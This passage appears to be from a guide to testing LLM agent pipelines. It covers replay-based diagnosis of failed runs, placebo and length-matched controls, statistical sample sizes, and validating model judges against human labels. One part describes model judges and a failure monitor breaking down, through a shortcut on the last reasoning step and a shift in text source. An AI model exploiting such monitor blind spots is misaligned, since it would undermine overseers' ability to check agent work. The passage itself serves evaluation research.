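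Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, scored diagnoses by replay instead of by agreement with a label. They collected 62 runs in which agents had failed at back-office work for a simulated online shop. Each of 13 models read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued from there five times. The score subtracts the results of a placebo, in which the agent repeats its own action at the same step:

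effect = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The placebo is essential because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When the researchers restarted the failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The first row of the age-limit table also serves as a placebo.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models proposed a better email, which succeeded in all five trials, while the placebo succeeded in one, a difference of 80 percentage points. Another model proposed changing the refund one step earlier. That change failed in all five trials, while the placebo at that step succeeded in three, so the change lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. A judge that read only the log might have found both diagnoses reasonable.

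The best model overall, Grok 4.7, had an average effect of 51.3 points. Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repair. The two rankings were only moderately correlated (0.43), so measuring agreement about the faulty step is not a good replacement for testing the repair.

A successful repair in replay shows that a change at that point works, but the trouble may have started elsewhere. If an agent has already acted on the damaged artifact, for example by sending an email, the tester has to undo that action as well. Adding the age limit makes the form longer, so a careful tester would include a version with an irrelevant line of the same length in its place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list such length-matched controls among the standard ways to edit an agent's history.

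The restored run may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Comparing copies with each other would not reveal this, so a tester needs to compare an unedited replay with the original.

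Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model, whose answers can vary even at its most predictable setting. In that case, the tester has to compare many runs with the change and many without. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by resampling one step and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes changes, although its validation used only synthetic cases. The trial pipeline is fairly easy to replay because its agents mostly read and write text.

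Running only the next decision takes less computation than running the rest of the pipeline. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits only the context at one decision point, since a full rerun may diverge for unrelated reasons. It sorts information failures into missing, degraded, buried and polluted. To test each in turn, a tester could remove a trial's age limit, replace it with "some exclusions", place it deep in a long note, or add a conflicting limit from another trial.

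### How many runs are enough?

A single run is weak evidence about any one case, because individual results vary much more between runs than the average over many cases does. Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice. It chose the same step 74% of the time. Its average score changed by 3.5 points between runs, but the scores for individual failures changed by 21 points on average.

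A system can still lose information even if a test finds no losses. If the true loss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 trials without a loss, the true rate could still be about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a loss.

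The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs on the same report usually aren't. Suppose the 60 trials are ten runs on each of six reports. If some reports always cause a loss and others never do, the tester has only six observations, and a clean result is compatible with a loss on 39% of reports. In less extreme cases, the usual correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of runs per report and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same report. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, 60 runs are worth about 11. Extra reports therefore usually add more than extra runs, though a few repeats are needed to tell an agent that always fails on a report from one that sometimes does. Xu and Gao handle the problem by resampling whole groups of runs from the same task when they calculate their intervals. The same caution applies to counts of software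 tests. Zhu and Shi warn that their 1,457 tests aren't independent observations, since many exercise related code.

When comparing two versions of a pipeline, the tester should run both on the same reports. Suppose the age limit survives on 73 of 100 reports with the old version and 85 with the new one:

| | New version keeps it | New version loses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version keeps it** | 70 | 3 |
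| **Old version loses it** | 15 | 12 |

Only the 18 reports where the versions differ help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur about 0.8% of the time. Treating the same results as two unrelated groups of 100 would give about 3.5%, which is weaker evidence.

Scoring many things also produces false alarms. Five items scored at three handoffs make 15 comparisons. If nothing has changed and the comparisons are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The tester should choose the main comparison beforehand and correct the rest for multiple comparisons. After such a correction, none of the 78 differences between pairs of models in *ReplayRCA* remained significant, so the top-ranked model's lead could be due to chance.

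### Checking a model judge against people

If a model scores the artifacts, at least two people should check it by labeling a sample without seeing its verdicts. They should answer narrow questions such as "Does the page say that the trial is unfinished?" People agree far more on such questions than on blame. In *AgentHallu*, for example, annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an answer was false.

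A judge can agree with most of the labels and still be useless. Only 64 of the 660 runs in Naagarajan and Streif's main test succeeded, so a judge that labeled every run a failure would be right 90% of the time. They tried a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, which labeled 99% of runs failures. Its confidence in those verdicts ranked the runs no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a successful conversation could end just like a failed one.

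As with uncertainty flags, the tester should report the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately. The two rates can also correct the measured loss rate:

true loss rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge finds 90% of losses and wrongly flags 5% of intact pages. If it flags 14% of pages, the true loss rate is about 11%. If it flags 6%, the true rate is only about 1%, and more than four in five of its flags are wrong. The team needs enough labelled examples to estimate the judge's detection and false-flag rates reliably. If the judge finds 45 of 50 known losses, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 79% to 96%. The labelled examples must also be different from the ones the team used to improve the judge's prompt.

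The sample should include losses that nobody planted. Xu and Gao trained small models to find planted errors in a text game, and these judges scored 99.7% to 100%. In nearly every run, the faulty step was the last one with any recorded reasoning. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most 9. Validating the trained judges only on the original runs would not have revealed this weakness.

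### When to run the test again

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* recommends testing again after any change to a prompt, model, tool or knowledge base. Changes to supporting software are also a reason to retest. One of Zhu and Shi's tests timed out under a newer version of a library, even though the project's requirements allowed that version.

Saved artifacts reduce the work of rerunning a test. If only the writing agent's prompt has changed, the tester can feed it the saved analyses. If the extraction agent has a new model, its forms will be different, so the tester has to rerun every later agent. A new judge can rescore the old artifacts, starting with the ones that people have labelled.

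The old version needs rerunning alongside the new one, because scores can differ between runs of the same version. When Canale and Soulis reworded the prompt for GPT-6 Luna, its score fell from 37.1 to 30.6. But it also fell, to 33.5, in a second run with the original prompt, and neither drop was statistically significant.

A judge may need to be checked again even if it hasn't changed. Naagarajan and Streif used a monitor that detected failed runs by comparing their text with that of successful ones. When they changed the model that played the customer in the conversations, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to chance, because the text now came from a different model. In a pipeline, changing one agent's model changes the text that every later check receives.
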